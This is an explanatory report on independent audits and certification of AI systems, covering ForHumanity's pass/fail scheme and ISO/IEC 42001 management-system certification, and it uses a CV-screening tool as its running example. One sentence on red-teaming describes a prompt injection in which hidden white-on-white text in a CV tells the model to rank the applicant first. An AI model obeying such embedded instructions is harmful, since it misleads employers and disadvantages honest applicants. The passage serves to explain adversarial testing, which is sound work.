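# Independent Third-Party Audits of AI Systems Against Criteria Drawn from Regulation

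## What an independent audit of an AI system is

In an independent audit of an AI system, an outside body examines the system against criteria fixed in advance, so that people outside the audited company can rely on the result. The system may be a tool that ranks job applicants, a program that reads medical scans, or a large general-purpose model on which other companies build their products. Some laws already require such audits, including New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that buyers, insurers and investors also have reason to want them, because many of the details that matter are confidential and take an expert to interpret.

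People use the word "audit" far more loosely than this. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 works on auditing AI as a whole system and found large gaps between those works and what older industries expect of an audit. Nearly two-thirds of the works proposed or conceptualised a method rather than applying an existing one. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" for the technical examination alone and calls the wider exercise "assurance", partly because "audit" sounds punitive. Brundage and colleagues' vocabulary is easier to work with. They use "assessment" as the general term, which covers both evaluation, which measures or analyses a system's properties, and verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true. An audit is one systematic, evidence-based kind of assessment.

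### The parts of an audit

Accountants have been defining what an audit is for longer than anyone else. *The five elements*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), begins with the involvement of three separate parties: a practitioner who examines the subject matter, a responsible party who answers for it, and at least one intended user other than the responsible party. For an AI system, these are the auditor, the auditee, and whoever relies on the result, such as a regulator, a customer or a job applicant. The other four elements are a subject matter, suitable criteria, evidence and a conclusion.

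An audit criterion is a single written requirement that the auditor checks against evidence. It must exist before the audit starts, and ISO/IEC's shared vocabulary, *Conformity assessment* (2020), makes this part of its definition of an audit. An auditor who chooses the criteria after seeing the results can make nearly any system pass. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by a team that audits hiring tools, adds that a criterion must let the auditor reach an unambiguous opinion from the available evidence, which a requirement like "The system shall be fair" does not.

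Fixed criteria also limit what an audit can find. Faveri and Auld (2023), in *Informing Possible Futures for the use of Third-Party Audits in AI Regulations*, stress that an audit is not an open-ended investigation. They give the example of the Rana Plaza factory, which the certification company TÜV India audited against a code of conduct for suppliers. The audit did not assess the building's structural soundness because the code did not cover it. The building collapsed in 2013, killing 1,134 workers. An audit therefore has to state its target of evaluation, meaning the exact system, components and boundaries it covers.

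*A Framework for Assurance Audits* describes two ways for an auditor to get evidence. In direct assessment, the auditor runs the tests. In indirect verification, the auditee runs them and submits the results, and the auditor checks the quality and truth of those results, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation. Direct assessment guards better against rubber-stamping, but indirect verification costs less, which matters when a company runs dozens or hundreds of algorithms.

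The auditor then publishes a conclusion and is accountable for it. If the conclusion is false, the auditor should risk losing its licence, a lawsuit, or at least its reputation. Independence matters for the same reason. The *Framework* defines an auditor as independent if it has no contract with the auditee, or if the auditee pays the fee under strict safeguards against conflicts of interest.

### One hiring tool, examined several ways

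Suppose a software firm sells a tool that reads CVs, scores each applicant and shows recruiters a ranked list. Several kinds of people might examine the tool, and each would produce something different.

The firm's own staff would produce an internal review: a memo to management saying that the training data are thin for older applicants and that the release should wait. Bringing in a contractor to write the memo does not make it independent. ISO/IEC count work that an outsider does on the firm's behalf and under its control as first-party, the same as if employees had done it. Outsiders seldom see the result in any case, as Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note in *Can AI be Auditable?*

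A consultant gives advice on an AI system and may also devise a better scoring method for it. The consultant then has a stake in the system and makes a poor auditor of it. An audit can be hard to distinguish from consulting. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) discusses the "cooperative audit" of Pymetrics, a maker of hiring tools, in which the company helped frame the auditors' questions. The paper regards the auditors' independence as compromised.

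Model testing would produce numbers such as the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the favoured group's. If the tool recommends 30 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men for interview, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The test does not determine whether 0.75 is acceptable.

Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, would produce a list of tricks that worked, such as a line of white text on a white page instructing the model to rank the applicant first. Brundage and colleagues describe the older practice of penetration testing, in which experts break into a computer network with the owner's permission, as a creative search for unexpected failures. Such a search is useful because it follows no checklist, but for the same reason, a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the tool is safe. Auditors can still use a red team's findings as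 evidence, and Brundage and colleagues want adversarial testing at the core of any audit for security or misuse.

Journalists might investigate an AI system from outside, with no access to the code, and publish an exposé. Sources disagree on whether this counts as an audit. Verma and colleagues use the term for the news organisation ProPublica's work on COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. *A Framework for Assurance Audits* does not use it for work done without formal access. It also distinguishes audits from risk assessments, because risk assessments end in an open list of possible harms rather than a result.

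In an independent audit of the CV tool, an outside body would give a finding on each criterion, supported by evidence, and an overall opinion. At least part of the result would be public. The people the audit serves include the applicant, who will never see the code.

The same tool shows why writers on auditing call AI systems socio-technical, meaning that their effects depend on the software together with the people, procedures and setting. *A Framework for Assurance Audits* gives an example in which recruiters are much more likely to contact candidates on the first page. Suppose men and women get nearly equal scores on average, but 14 of the 20 people on that page are men. A test of average scores would find almost nothing wrong, even though the interview list would be lopsided. An employer who showed 100 names per page might get a different result from the same software. Davis and colleagues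 report that aerospace certification expects auditors to test at the level where a fault would occur, which means testing the whole system for system-level faults. AI practice falls short of this standard, and they cite a count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI assessed the model and only 3% assessed the full system.

Criteria are industry-agnostic if they can apply to AI systems in any sector, with sector-specific detail added where necessary. For example, one criterion in the *Framework* requires the auditee to have someone accountable for the risk of disparate impact, meaning outcomes that fall unequally on different groups. This would suit a lender or a hospital as well as the seller of the CV tool. Another criterion, which requires significance tests that satisfy the US guidelines on employee selection, makes sense only in hiring.

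### From a law to a certificate

Laws are rarely written so that an auditor can check compliance line by line, so someone has to turn them into criteria. Local Law 144 requires "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" that includes, at a minimum, an analysis of disparate impact by sex and by race or ethnicity. *A Framework for Assurance Audits* turns this requirement into 14 criteria. Eight concern the analysis, such as defining what counts as a positive outcome and describing the dataset. The other six concern governance and risk assessment, which the law doesn't mention. The paper includes them on the grounds that a bias calculation is unreliable without them. That may well be right, but it shows how much discretion the drafter of criteria has.

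A certification body then audits the system against the criteria and issues a certificate if the system meets them. ISO/IEC define certification as third-party attestation, a statement from an independent body that the object has met the requirements. The certificate is not in itself a legal guarantee. The body repeats its checks at intervals and can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the system no longer meets the requirements.

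An accreditation body, usually a national one, examines the certification body and attests to its competence, impartiality and consistent operation. It does not examine the CV tool. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, writes many of the standards involved but does not certify anyone. ISO says that accreditation is not compulsory and that a certification body without it may still be reputable. National accreditation bodies belong to an international association, Global Accreditation Cooperation.

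An audit moves distrust from the company to its auditor, who then needs auditing too. *A Framework for Assurance Audits* calls this the "regress of mistrust", a phrase from the accounting scholar Michael Power. The *Framework*'s partial remedy is to publish the criteria and the results, so that outsiders can judge some of the work for themselves.

"Certified" can also mean different things, depending on what is being certified. *Certification Body Accreditation*, a page from UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, lists separate standards for accrediting those who certify management systems, people and products.

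| What the certificate covers | Standard for the certifier | In the case of the CV tool | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | ISO/IEC 17024 | An individual has passed an examination in auditing hiring tools | Whether anyone has audited this tool |
| An organisation's management system | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | The firm has working procedures for finding and handling AI risks | Whether this tool treats applicants acceptably |
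| A product, process or service | ISO/IEC 17065 | The tool, in a stated version and use, meets the criteria | Whether the firm's next tool will |

A seller has an incentive to let customers confuse certification of its management system with an audit of its AI system. A firm with a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, can truthfully call itself certified even if no outsider has examined how its tool ranks women.

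### The model from accounting

Much of the above comes from financial auditing, which most proposals for AI audits cite as a source. Public companies prepare their accounts under common rules, which in the United States are the Generally Accepted Accounting Principles. An outside firm examines the accounts and the private records behind them, then gives an opinion that investors rely on. The law also restricts what other business the firm may do with its client.

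These restrictions owe a good deal to one disaster. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to an essay in Communications of the ACM by ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes audit criteria for AI. Andersen was checking arrangements it had helped to design, and had $52 million a year to lose by objecting. After Enron's collapse Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. The act created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies, and it makes the lead partner on each audit rotate. In ForHumanity's paraphrase, an auditor may take no other benefit from a client, nobody who helped the client prepare may audit it, and a third party must write the rules. (ForHumanity is itself a third party that writes rules, so it has an interest in this reading.)

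Brundage and colleagues apply the model of financial auditing to AI fairly directly. The "system card" that a developer publishes about a new model's behaviour and risks corresponds to the financial statement, and the developer's safety measures correspond to internal controls. Brundage and colleagues also apply the warnings about financial audits to AI. Financial audits have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud, inspectors keep finding auditors who follow checklists mechanically, and the public often believes that an audit guarantees honesty when the auditor promises only reasonable assurance.

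The analogy is weakest on measurement. A dollar of revenue means much the same in two sets of books, but harms from AI have no agreed unit that would allow an unfair rejection to be compared with a leaked file or a chatbot that encourages self-harm. Even one kind of harm can be measured in more than one way. Suppose the employer using the CV tool interviews those 30 women and 40 men and hires 9 of the women and 10 of the men. The impact ratio was 0.75 for interviews but is 0.09 / 0.10 = 0.9 for hires, and both figures are correct. *A Framework for Assurance Audits* leaves it to the auditor to judge whether the auditee picked the appropriate measure, and concedes that experts disagree about how to define fairness in numbers at all.

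ICAEW's rules for accountants require a subject matter that an auditor can measure consistently against the criteria. Whether an AI tool is fair doesn't meet this requirement until someone chooses a measure of fairness, and most of the disagreement is about which measure to choose. An auditor can easily check whether a firm published its impact ratio, calculated in a specified way, but the answer is less useful to the applicant.

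Financial and AI audits also differ in two smaller ways. A financial auditor chooses among four standard opinions that investors understand, while AI auditing has no settled equivalent, and Local Law 144 does not require a tool to pass its audit. Financial accounts also cover a period that has ended, whereas an AI system keeps changing, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion about one can become misleading within days or weeks.

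A defender of the analogy with financial auditing can reply that accounting also needs plenty of judgement, and that having a common unit of measurement did not protect Enron's shareholders. This seems right up to a point. The institutions of financial auditing probably transfer to AI better than its measurements do. Outside auditors, limits on consulting and inspection of the auditors' work would all make sense even without a unit of harm.

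### The early academic case

*Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* (Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, 2021) argued that AI systems should be independently audited, as companies' financial accounts are. Its twenty authors included engineers at NASA, a reinsurance executive and a former chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board. They thought that the many published lists of AI ethics principles gave little practical help with design or use, and proposed three "AAA" principles instead: an assessment of risks before deployment, an audit trail like an aircraft's flight recorder, and adherence to the rules of each jurisdiction. Auditors would check whether a system meets binary (yes-or-no) criteria drawn from existing laws, guidelines and best practices. Each industry would have its own national oversight board. Insurers could enforce the scheme by refusing to cover unaudited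 systems, courts by treating an audit as part of reasonable care, and government agencies through fines or closure.

The paper is a proposal that Falco and colleagues say needs testing on working systems. They also admit that AI auditors were not legally liable for false reports at the time and risked mainly their reputations, which is a large gap in a plan that relies on trusting auditors. Three of the authors declared ties to ForHumanity, one of them as its executive director.

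### Where the views part

Most people in this debate accept that an auditor should be independent and work from evidence, but they disagree about what the auditor should report. ForHumanity wants a pass or a fail on every criterion. Supporters of international standards rely on accredited certifiers, and the EU's AI Act gives some of this work to notified bodies, which are certification bodies that a member state has designated. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep access and to state how much confidence their conclusions deserve. Critics doubt that anyone should rely much on audits.

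These positions depend on more specific questions. Should an audit of a CV-screening tool cover only the model, or also the recruiters, or the whole company? Can the same criteria be used for hiring, medicine and banking? If the tool scores the same CV differently from one day to the next, what would it mean for it to pass? Who decides whether an auditor is competent, and how independent can an auditor be when the organization being audited pays? US states have begun to legislate on this. Where governments have already made audits compulsory, did the audits change anything?

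## Pass/fail certification of each system against criteria written from the law

ForHumanity wants auditors to judge each AI system either compliant or non-compliant. The charity was founded in 2016 and first wrote about its Independent Audit of AI Systems in 2017. Its volunteers have since drafted thousands of binary criteria from laws such as the EU's AI Act and General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). ForHumanity also wants governments to require regular audits against such criteria, as they did for company accounts.

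### The case for two answers

ForHumanity's *Independent Audit of AI Systems* argues that an auditor who is liable for a false certificate will play safe when a criterion is ambiguous and presume that the company has not complied. Suppose a criterion says that an employer must oversee its CV-screening tool adequately. One auditor might accept a monthly meeting, while another might want a person to read every rejected CV. The employer can't tell in advance which standard it will have to meet, and an applicant can't tell what the certificate means. A criterion that requires the employer to name someone who can override the ranking, and to log every override, is much less ambiguous.

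Clear criteria also let a company build compliance into a system from the start, and they should make certificates from different auditors mean roughly the same thing. Because the criteria come from the law, auditors can check for breaches every year, whereas a regulator with a small staff mostly acts after a complaint.

ForHumanity does not let an auditor certify a system as partly compliant. This rule is attractive because it stops a company with excellent security and no bias testing from averaging its scores on the two and advertising the result.

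Writing criteria from the law also leaves political questions to legislators. ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems* (2023) explains that the charity itself upholds gender equality, but will leave it out of the criteria for a country that does not recognise it. A certificate is therefore evidence that a system follows local law, and may not cover kinds of unfairness that the law does not address.

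Binary criteria narrow the auditor's judgement but don't remove it. A company meets a requirement by satisfying it "sufficiently", and the certification body alone decides what is sufficient, with the help of templates and notes from ForHumanity. If the contract provides for it, the auditor's report can also grade compliance as "sufficient" or "mature", but this distinction doesn't affect whether the company gets a certificate.

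### From contract to certificate

The manual gives the fullest account of how an audit runs. The audit begins with a contract between the company and a certification body, in which the company defines the target of evaluation. The company supplies a data-flow diagram showing where personal data enter the system, where they go and who handles them. It also marks the "beginnings and ends" of the processing. For the CV tool, the beginning might be when an applicant uploads a CV, and the end might be the ranked list, the invitation to interview or the hire. The company must identify the AI component, give its legal basis for using the data, and list any variables that could stand in for sensitive traits. It must also justify leaving out any neighbouring system.

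A company has an interest in drawing this boundary narrowly. An employer could keep its recruiters' habits out of the audit, for example, by ending the target at the ranked list. To guard against this, ForHumanity requires that the definition not mislead the people whose data the system uses or anyone else outside the company. But the company still proposes the boundary, and ForHumanity's *UK GDPR*, which describes a scheme for Britain's version of the GDPR, leaves the company responsible for submitting all the necessary systems.

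The certification body next draws up a plan covering the target, the laws that apply, the documents the auditor expects to see, the schedule of tests and any access to sites or networks. The two sides confirm the scope and who will take part at an opening meeting.

Every criterion comes with a type of evidence. The auditor may ask for a different type if it gives more assurance, but not if it gives less. The manual has six types:

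- a signed contract
- past correspondence
- an internal log, register or database
- an internal procedure manual, detailed enough to show that staff actually follow it (a high-level policy won't do)
- a public disclosure
- physical testing, in which the auditor examines records of past events, watches staff do something such as restore a backup, or runs a technical test such as checking that network traffic is encrypted

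The auditor gives the company no feedback during the audit. At a closing meeting, the company receives a report and either a certificate or a letter of non-compliance. The report lists the software versions the auditor inspected, the inspection dates and, if the system failed, its deficiencies. It has a private version and a public version. The contents of the public version depend on what local law requires, so applicants in some countries could get very little information.

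### SHALL, SHOULD and MAY

ForHumanity writes its criteria with three verbs, and a company satisfies each in a different way.

SHALL marks a requirement that the law demands or that ForHumanity considers essential for protecting people. In both cases, ForHumanity must have judged the requirement feasible. A system that fails any SHALL criterion fails the audit.

SHOULD marks a recommendation. A company can either follow it or document the risk of not following it and explain why it finds that risk tolerable. The UK GDPR scheme seems to include an example. The law calls for a data protection officer, and ForHumanity encourages companies to also set up a committee under that officer. A company that doesn't want the committee would still pass if it documented its reasons.

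In a criterion, MAY marks a free choice. The company satisfies the criterion by recording what it chose, with the pros and cons. The company may then have to meet further criteria that follow from the choice.

A company could therefore decline every recommendation in a scheme and still earn a full certificate, provided it kept good records. This is defensible, since a ten-person firm shouldn't need every best practice that a bank can afford. But it means two systems with the same certificate can differ a good deal in how carefully their owners run them.

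### Committees, and a substitute for small firms

ForHumanity thinks that a rule addressed to "the organisation" lets everyone in it blame someone else. Its schemes therefore require an Algorithmic Risk Committee and an Ethics Committee, and sometimes a specialist committee, such as one on children's data. The risk committee covers matters such as bias, security and whether a model still works as conditions change. The ethics committee handles choices that have no purely technical answer, such as how large a gap between groups is acceptable. Under the UK GDPR scheme, the board must endorse the committees and is accountable for systemic failures.

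The manual acknowledges that one person can dominate a committee and that members who all think alike can become an echo chamber. ForHumanity argues that committees still reduce the risk of relying on one expert, who may be wrong or may leave.

A small firm can give a committee's duties to a single officer, who must report directly to top management. The certification body prepares a Duty Designation Letter listing the criteria that this officer takes over, and the board, the chief executive and the officer sign it. The certification report must state that the arrangement is riskier and less mature than a committee. The concession is sensible, but it means the certification body drafts part of the client's governance before auditing it.

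### Keeping the certificate

A certificate lasts 12 months unless the law sets another period. If ForHumanity changes the criteria during the year, the company has until its next annual audit to meet the new ones. It may need a new certificate sooner if the system changes significantly, the company is taken over, someone complains or a regulator intervenes.

The manual often requires a company to hold several certificates at once. ForHumanity calls it "nonsensical" to check a system against the AI Act but ignore the GDPR when the system uses personal data, so a company with such a system must satisfy both schemes within the same 12 months.

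The certification body can issue the company a written warning that sets out a remedy and a deadline. Grounds include misusing the certification mark, failing to keep evidence or monitor the system, and missing agreed performance thresholds. A data breach can also lead to a warning, as can the start of an investigation into whether the company misled the auditor.

Many of the same failures are also grounds for withdrawing a certificate, as are action by a regulator, a successful lawsuit about the certified system, a material change in how the company governs it, and fraud. The certification body decides whether to warn or withdraw. ForHumanity could have made withdrawal automatic on some of these grounds, and it's a little surprising that it left so much discretion here, given how hard it tries to limit discretion over granting certificates.

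### Who does what

ForHumanity divides the work so that no one checks their own advice, as Enron's auditor did.

| Role | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria writer (ForHumanity) | Writes the criteria and certifies individual auditors | Must be a non-profit, independent of auditors and consultants |
| Certification body | Audits the system and grants or refuses the certificate | Is liable for a false certificate and may not advise a client it audits |
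| Pre-audit consultant | Helps the company prepare, in private | May not audit that client or guarantee a pass |
| Accreditation body | Checks the certification body's skills and finances | Does not audit the AI system |
| Regulator or legislature | Approves criteria, bans some systems and enforces the law | Leaves routine audits to private firms |

ForHumanity allows a firm to audit one client and consult for another, but not to do both for the same client within 12 months. It also forbids auditors and consultants from repeatedly referring clients to each other, because an auditor who depends on a consultant for clients has a reason to pass those clients.

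### Four criteria for the CV tool

Suppose the employer that bought the CV-screening tool wants a certificate for it. ForHumanity's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT) Use Case Definitions*, a draft from January 2026, sorts hiring and workplace software into 14 groups. The tool falls under recruiting and hiring, as a "resume scoring (ranking)" algorithm. If the employer lists only that use in the target of evaluation, it can ignore the criteria for other uses, such as scheduling shifts or dismissing staff. The draft defines uses of software but doesn't include tests for them, so the four criteria in this example come from other ForHumanity documents. They would not all belong to the same scheme.

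The first criterion concerns whether the employer needed an AI tool at all. Under ForHumanity's *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement* (2026), the buyer's business team must research a range of solutions, including some without AI, and document its conclusions. The employer produces a report comparing the tool with the cost of two more recruiters, and the auditor marks the criterion as met without judging whether the employer chose well. ForHumanity also has companies write a necessity assessment, which covers whether each item of personal data is vital. *Necessity Assessment Body of Knowledge & Template* (Leong and Chung, 2026) describes this as a process to repeat at every stage of a system's life. If the tool reads graduation dates, which reveal an applicant's age, the employer would have to explain why it needs them.

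The second criterion comes from the UK GDPR scheme. An employer that uses an AI component from an outside firm must document that the component has its own ForHumanity certificate. The kind of certificate depends on whether the firm used British people's data to build the component and whether the firm and the employer built it together. If the component has no certificate, the employer fails, however good the tool is. If few suppliers hold ForHumanity certificates, this criterion would stop most buyers from being certified.

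The third criterion is about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. ForHumanity requires everyone who oversees a system to have training on this bias, with a traceable record for each person. The employer has records of 11 of its 12 recruiters completing the course, so it does not meet the criterion until the last one does. The gap is easy to check and fix, but completing the course is weak evidence that recruiters now look past the first page of candidates.

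The fourth concerns unequal results for men and women. In the procurement guidance, ForHumanity defines adverse impact as a selection rate below a fairness threshold, "e.g., 70%, 80%, 90%", which the Ethics Committee sets. The tool recommended 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 75%. If the threshold is applied to that ratio, the tool meets 70% but not 80% or 90%, so one employer's committee could find it acceptable while another's treats the result as a warning sign. A ratio below the threshold need not mean an automatic fail, but under the manual a company that stops meeting its own agreed thresholds can lose its certificate.

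An auditor could answer all four with a yes or a no, as ForHumanity promises. But the answer to the fourth, which probably matters most to applicants, depends on a number the employer picked.

### What has changed since the 2023 manual

ForHumanity now builds its schemes on a common base, described in its *CORE AAA System Governance* (AAA stands for AI, algorithmic and autonomous). The base covers the governance that any organisation would need, and ForHumanity calls it a prerequisite for all its other schemes. It has one version for providers, who develop systems, and one for deployers, who use them.

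ForHumanity's *EU AI Act* describes a second pair of schemes, again for providers and deployers, which the charity began drafting in April 2021 for auditors and notified bodies. The 2026 hiring draft allows either the CORE scheme or the AI Act scheme as its base, so the prerequisite seems less strict than the CORE page implies. The hiring draft is also less strict about privacy than the manual, since it only suggests pairing the hiring certificate with a GDPR one, along with others for cybersecurity and disability access.

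The procurement guidance also changes the rules on evidence. It adds employee handbooks and diagrams, increasing the types of evidence from six to eight. It drops MAY entirely, and SHOULD is now a recommendation that the auditor evaluates "in context". It isn't obvious how an auditor would do this without the sort of judgement that binary criteria are supposed to avoid. These changes may not apply everywhere, because the guidance is for organisations buying AI and is not itself a certification scheme.

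### Approvals and certificates

ForHumanity has had little visible success with regulators. In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) approves the criteria for UK GDPR certification, and accredited bodies then assess organisations and issue the certificates, according to ICO's *Certification schemes*. ForHumanity submitted its UK GDPR scheme to the ICO, and in July 2026 still listed it as "in progress". In March 2021 it began a scheme for the Children's Code, Britain's privacy rules for online services that children are likely to use. ForHumanity's *Children's Code* lists that scheme as "waiting for approval by ICO".

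As of 2024, the ICO had approved five schemes (ICO, 2024), none of them ForHumanity's. They cover the disposal of IT equipment, age checks and children's privacy, training providers, and legal services. One of them, an Age Appropriate Design scheme listed in *A-H*, part of the ICO's public register, seems to compete directly with ForHumanity's work on the Children's Code.

There seems to be no public record of any regulator or accreditation body approving a ForHumanity scheme, or of any AI system earning a ForHumanity certificate. ForHumanity's *Projects* lists schemes for places including Brazil and Bermuda but mentions no approvals and gives no count of certificates. Unpublished certificates may exist, since the manual lets a company keep its result confidential where the law does not require disclosure. But a certificate is meant to reassure outsiders, so a company that had one would usually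 want to publicize it.

Some individuals hold ForHumanity certificates. EIN Presswire's *Wells Ye Earns Prestigious ForHumanity Certified AI Auditor Designation* (2025) announced that the founder of the hiring platform EmployJoy.ai had qualified as an auditor under the CORE scheme. The press release presents this as a milestone for the platform, although the certificate covers the founder, not the product.

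ForHumanity's 2023 manual describes criteria that government agencies have approved. Its 2026 hiring draft also allows criteria to gain authority through "common practice in the marketplace". ForHumanity cites American accounting as a precedent, saying that the market adopted common rules in 1973 and the federal government followed later. This could happen again, but companies would need a reason to adopt the criteria before the government does, and European law now gives them less reason to do so. An amendment to the AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, until December 2027 at the earliest.

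### Can the documents be in order while the system does harm?

Five of the manual's six types of evidence are documents. To show that it decided properly, a company can produce minutes of the debate, papers weighing the trade-offs and a note of the remaining risk. ForHumanity deliberately does not prescribe what the company should decide, beyond what the criteria require. An employer could therefore hold the meetings, file the minutes and keep using a tool that puts 14 men among the 20 people on its first page.

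ForHumanity does not accept a plan as evidence that anyone carried it out, and its manual describes risk mitigations as meaningless if a company discusses them but does not implement them. Auditors can physically test the system. The company must keep monitoring it after the audit and can lose its certificate if the results drift. The paperwork also records who made a decision, which makes it harder for them to deny knowing about a risk.

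These replies address negligence better than bad faith. ForHumanity's *Auditing AI and Autonomous systems* concedes that fraud "will ALWAYS defeat a transparent system", because published rules also show cheats how to get round them. ForHumanity therefore designs for companies that want to comply and leaves the rest to the law and the market. That approach is reasonable, but it means a certificate should offer less reassurance to someone who suspects the company of lying.

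Physical testing is probably the best reply, but it has become slightly weaker. Under the 2026 procurement guidance, this evidence can be documentation of interviews, inspections or technical tests. Auditors who rely on the company's own records of those tests will catch fewer false results than auditors who run some themselves.

A pass/fail criterion could meet this objection by setting a measurable limit, such as requiring the tool to put women on the first page at no less than 80% of the rate for men. A tool below that limit would fail, however well the employer had recorded its deliberations. But laws seldom contain such a number, and ForHumanity is reluctant to legislate by inventing one. It usually requires the company to choose and justify a threshold, which brings back the problem of the employer's ethics committee.

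### Is one charity doing too many jobs?

ForHumanity writes the criteria, trains and examines the auditors, and licenses the firms that use its work commercially. Those firms owe it a fee when they earn revenue from an audit, and it can inspect their working papers. An auditor or company that thinks a criterion is wrong can appeal to ForHumanity's executive director, who may consult a small committee of ForHumanity fellows. The charity also campaigns for governments to make audits compulsory, which would presumably increase its licence income a great deal.

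In ForHumanity's defence, maintaining the criteria costs money, and the charity has no shareholders. It does not charge companies for a pass. It gives all licensees the same non-negotiable terms and lets anyone help draft the criteria. It compares itself to the private board that writes American accounting rules. Once a regulator has approved a set of criteria, only the regulator can change them, and national accreditation bodies are also supposed to review ForHumanity's work.

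The comparison with accounting holds for writing the rules. It is weaker for the rest of ForHumanity's work, because ForHumanity does some of both jobs, while in American accounting a separate board oversees the auditors.

A body that earns licence fees from each audit might make its criteria lax, but it might equally make them long and complicated, so that companies need more certificates and more help. The concurrent certificates could have this effect, though there is a sound legal reason for them. The best protection would be a regulator that reads the criteria and can reject them. ForHumanity's design includes such a regulator, but without its approval the charity is still the main judge of its own criteria.

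## Certification through international standards and accredited bodies

While ForHumanity waits for a regulator to approve its criteria, other bodies already certify how companies manage quality and information security. The main alternative to ForHumanity's scheme is to extend this work to AI. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, is among those that prefer international standards. The central standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI in general, not any one system. The EU's AI Act uses some of the same institutions to assess particular systems, but for most of the uses it lists as high-risk, including CV screening, it lets the system's maker do the assessment.

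### The case for institutions that already exist

A firm certified under ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for information security, knows how to prepare its records, host an auditor and fix the problems the auditor finds. Its certifier has trained staff, insurance and a procedure for appeals. Extending this arrangement to AI should be quicker and cheaper than persuading regulators, auditors and buyers to accept a new one.

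Certificates can also be accepted abroad. National accreditation bodies check one another's work through Global Accreditation Cooperation and agree to recognise the resulting accreditations, so a buyer in Japan has grounds to accept a certificate from Norway without ordering a second audit. There is some demand for this. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, found that most of the 24 countries they examined were weaker at evaluating AI and verifying compliance than at setting up institutions. They want countries to produce safety evidence that others can compare and review, though a management certificate would supply only a small part of it.

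Perhaps the best argument for accredited certification is that someone checks the certifiers. BSI (2025), Britain's national standards body, warns of a "wild west" of AI auditors, because hundreds of British firms offer assurance for AI and many of them also develop AI. BSI sells certification, so it would gain if buyers avoided those firms. Still, anyone can issue a certificate, and a buyer can't easily tell whether it followed a careful audit. An accreditation body can judge this better because it reads the certifier's files and watches its auditors work. It can also withdraw the certifier's accreditation.

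### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines

ISO/IEC 42006, the ISO/IEC standard for certifiers, roughly defines an AI management system as the set of policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation provides, develops or uses AI (ISO/IEC, 2025). For the firm that makes the CV tool, the system would include the rule on who approves a release, the record of who approved the last one, and the procedure for handling complaints from rejected applicants. The employer that uses the tool could have its own management system and seek a separate certificate.

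The firm first decides which parts of its business the certificate will cover. It then assesses the risks of its AI and the effects on people, and chooses controls to deal with them. It lists these controls in a "statement of applicability" and explains why it left out any that the standard suggests.

The auditor checks that the firm did all this and that it follows its own procedures. One way is to start with a problem and trace it through the firm's records. If a customer complained that the tool was rejecting older applicants, the auditor could check who received the complaint, what they did and whether the risk assessment changed. ISO/IEC 42006 requires audit teams to be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the relevant part of the management system.

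This process does not require the auditor to test the tool. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum impact ratio, so a firm whose tool recommends women at 75% of the rate for men could earn a certificate if it had measured the gap, assessed the risk and dealt with it under its own policy. A client can also ask to withhold confidential material, such as source code and raw data, and the certifier then decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without it. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the client grants access.

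ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems, sets a three-year cycle. In the first stage of the initial audit, auditors read the firm's documents and check that it is ready for the second stage, when they return to see whether staff do what the documents describe. After that, they carry out a smaller surveillance audit at least once a year, and audit the whole management system again before the certificate expires.

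Certifiers also treat failures less strictly than ForHumanity does. A major nonconformity, such as having no risk assessment at all, blocks the certificate until the firm fixes it, but for a minor one the certifier can accept a plan to fix it. Under ForHumanity's rules, the employer with training records for only 11 of its 12 recruiters could not pass. A management-system auditor would probably call the gap minor and grant the certificate. This approach seems more sensible, but it brings back the discretion that ForHumanity wants to remove.

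If a client keeps falling short of the standard or refuses a surveillance audit, the certifier suspends its certificate. If the client still doesn't fix the problem, the certifier withdraws the certificate or reduces how much of the client's business it covers.

### Rules for the certifiers

BSI published ISO/IEC 42001 in late 2023, but ISO/IEC 42006, which sets rules for the bodies that certify against it, followed only in July 2025. BSI had by then certified companies including KPMG Australia, so auditors issued the earliest certificates without international rules specific to auditing AI.

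ISO/IEC 42006 now sets minimum qualifications. Each auditor needs:

- education or training equivalent to university level
- four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI
- 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems
- ten days of auditing, or three management-system audits, within the last five years

Personal auditor certificates can be part of the evidence. A team leader would normally have taken part in three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but three information-security audits can count instead until the end of 2027.

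ISO/IEC requires every auditor to know the risks of the client's industry, and the audit team as a whole to understand the kinds of AI involved. These requirements matter because one year of work with AI isn't much preparation for judging, for example, how a hospital supplier assesses its image-reading software. The person who makes the final decision may know less, provided that a qualified colleague reviews the audit report.

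The rules on impartiality are stricter than the qualification requirements. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, and the standard explicitly forbids relabelling these as "inspections" or "assessments" to avoid the rule. It may teach public courses and point out weaknesses during an audit, but it may not recommend specific remedies.

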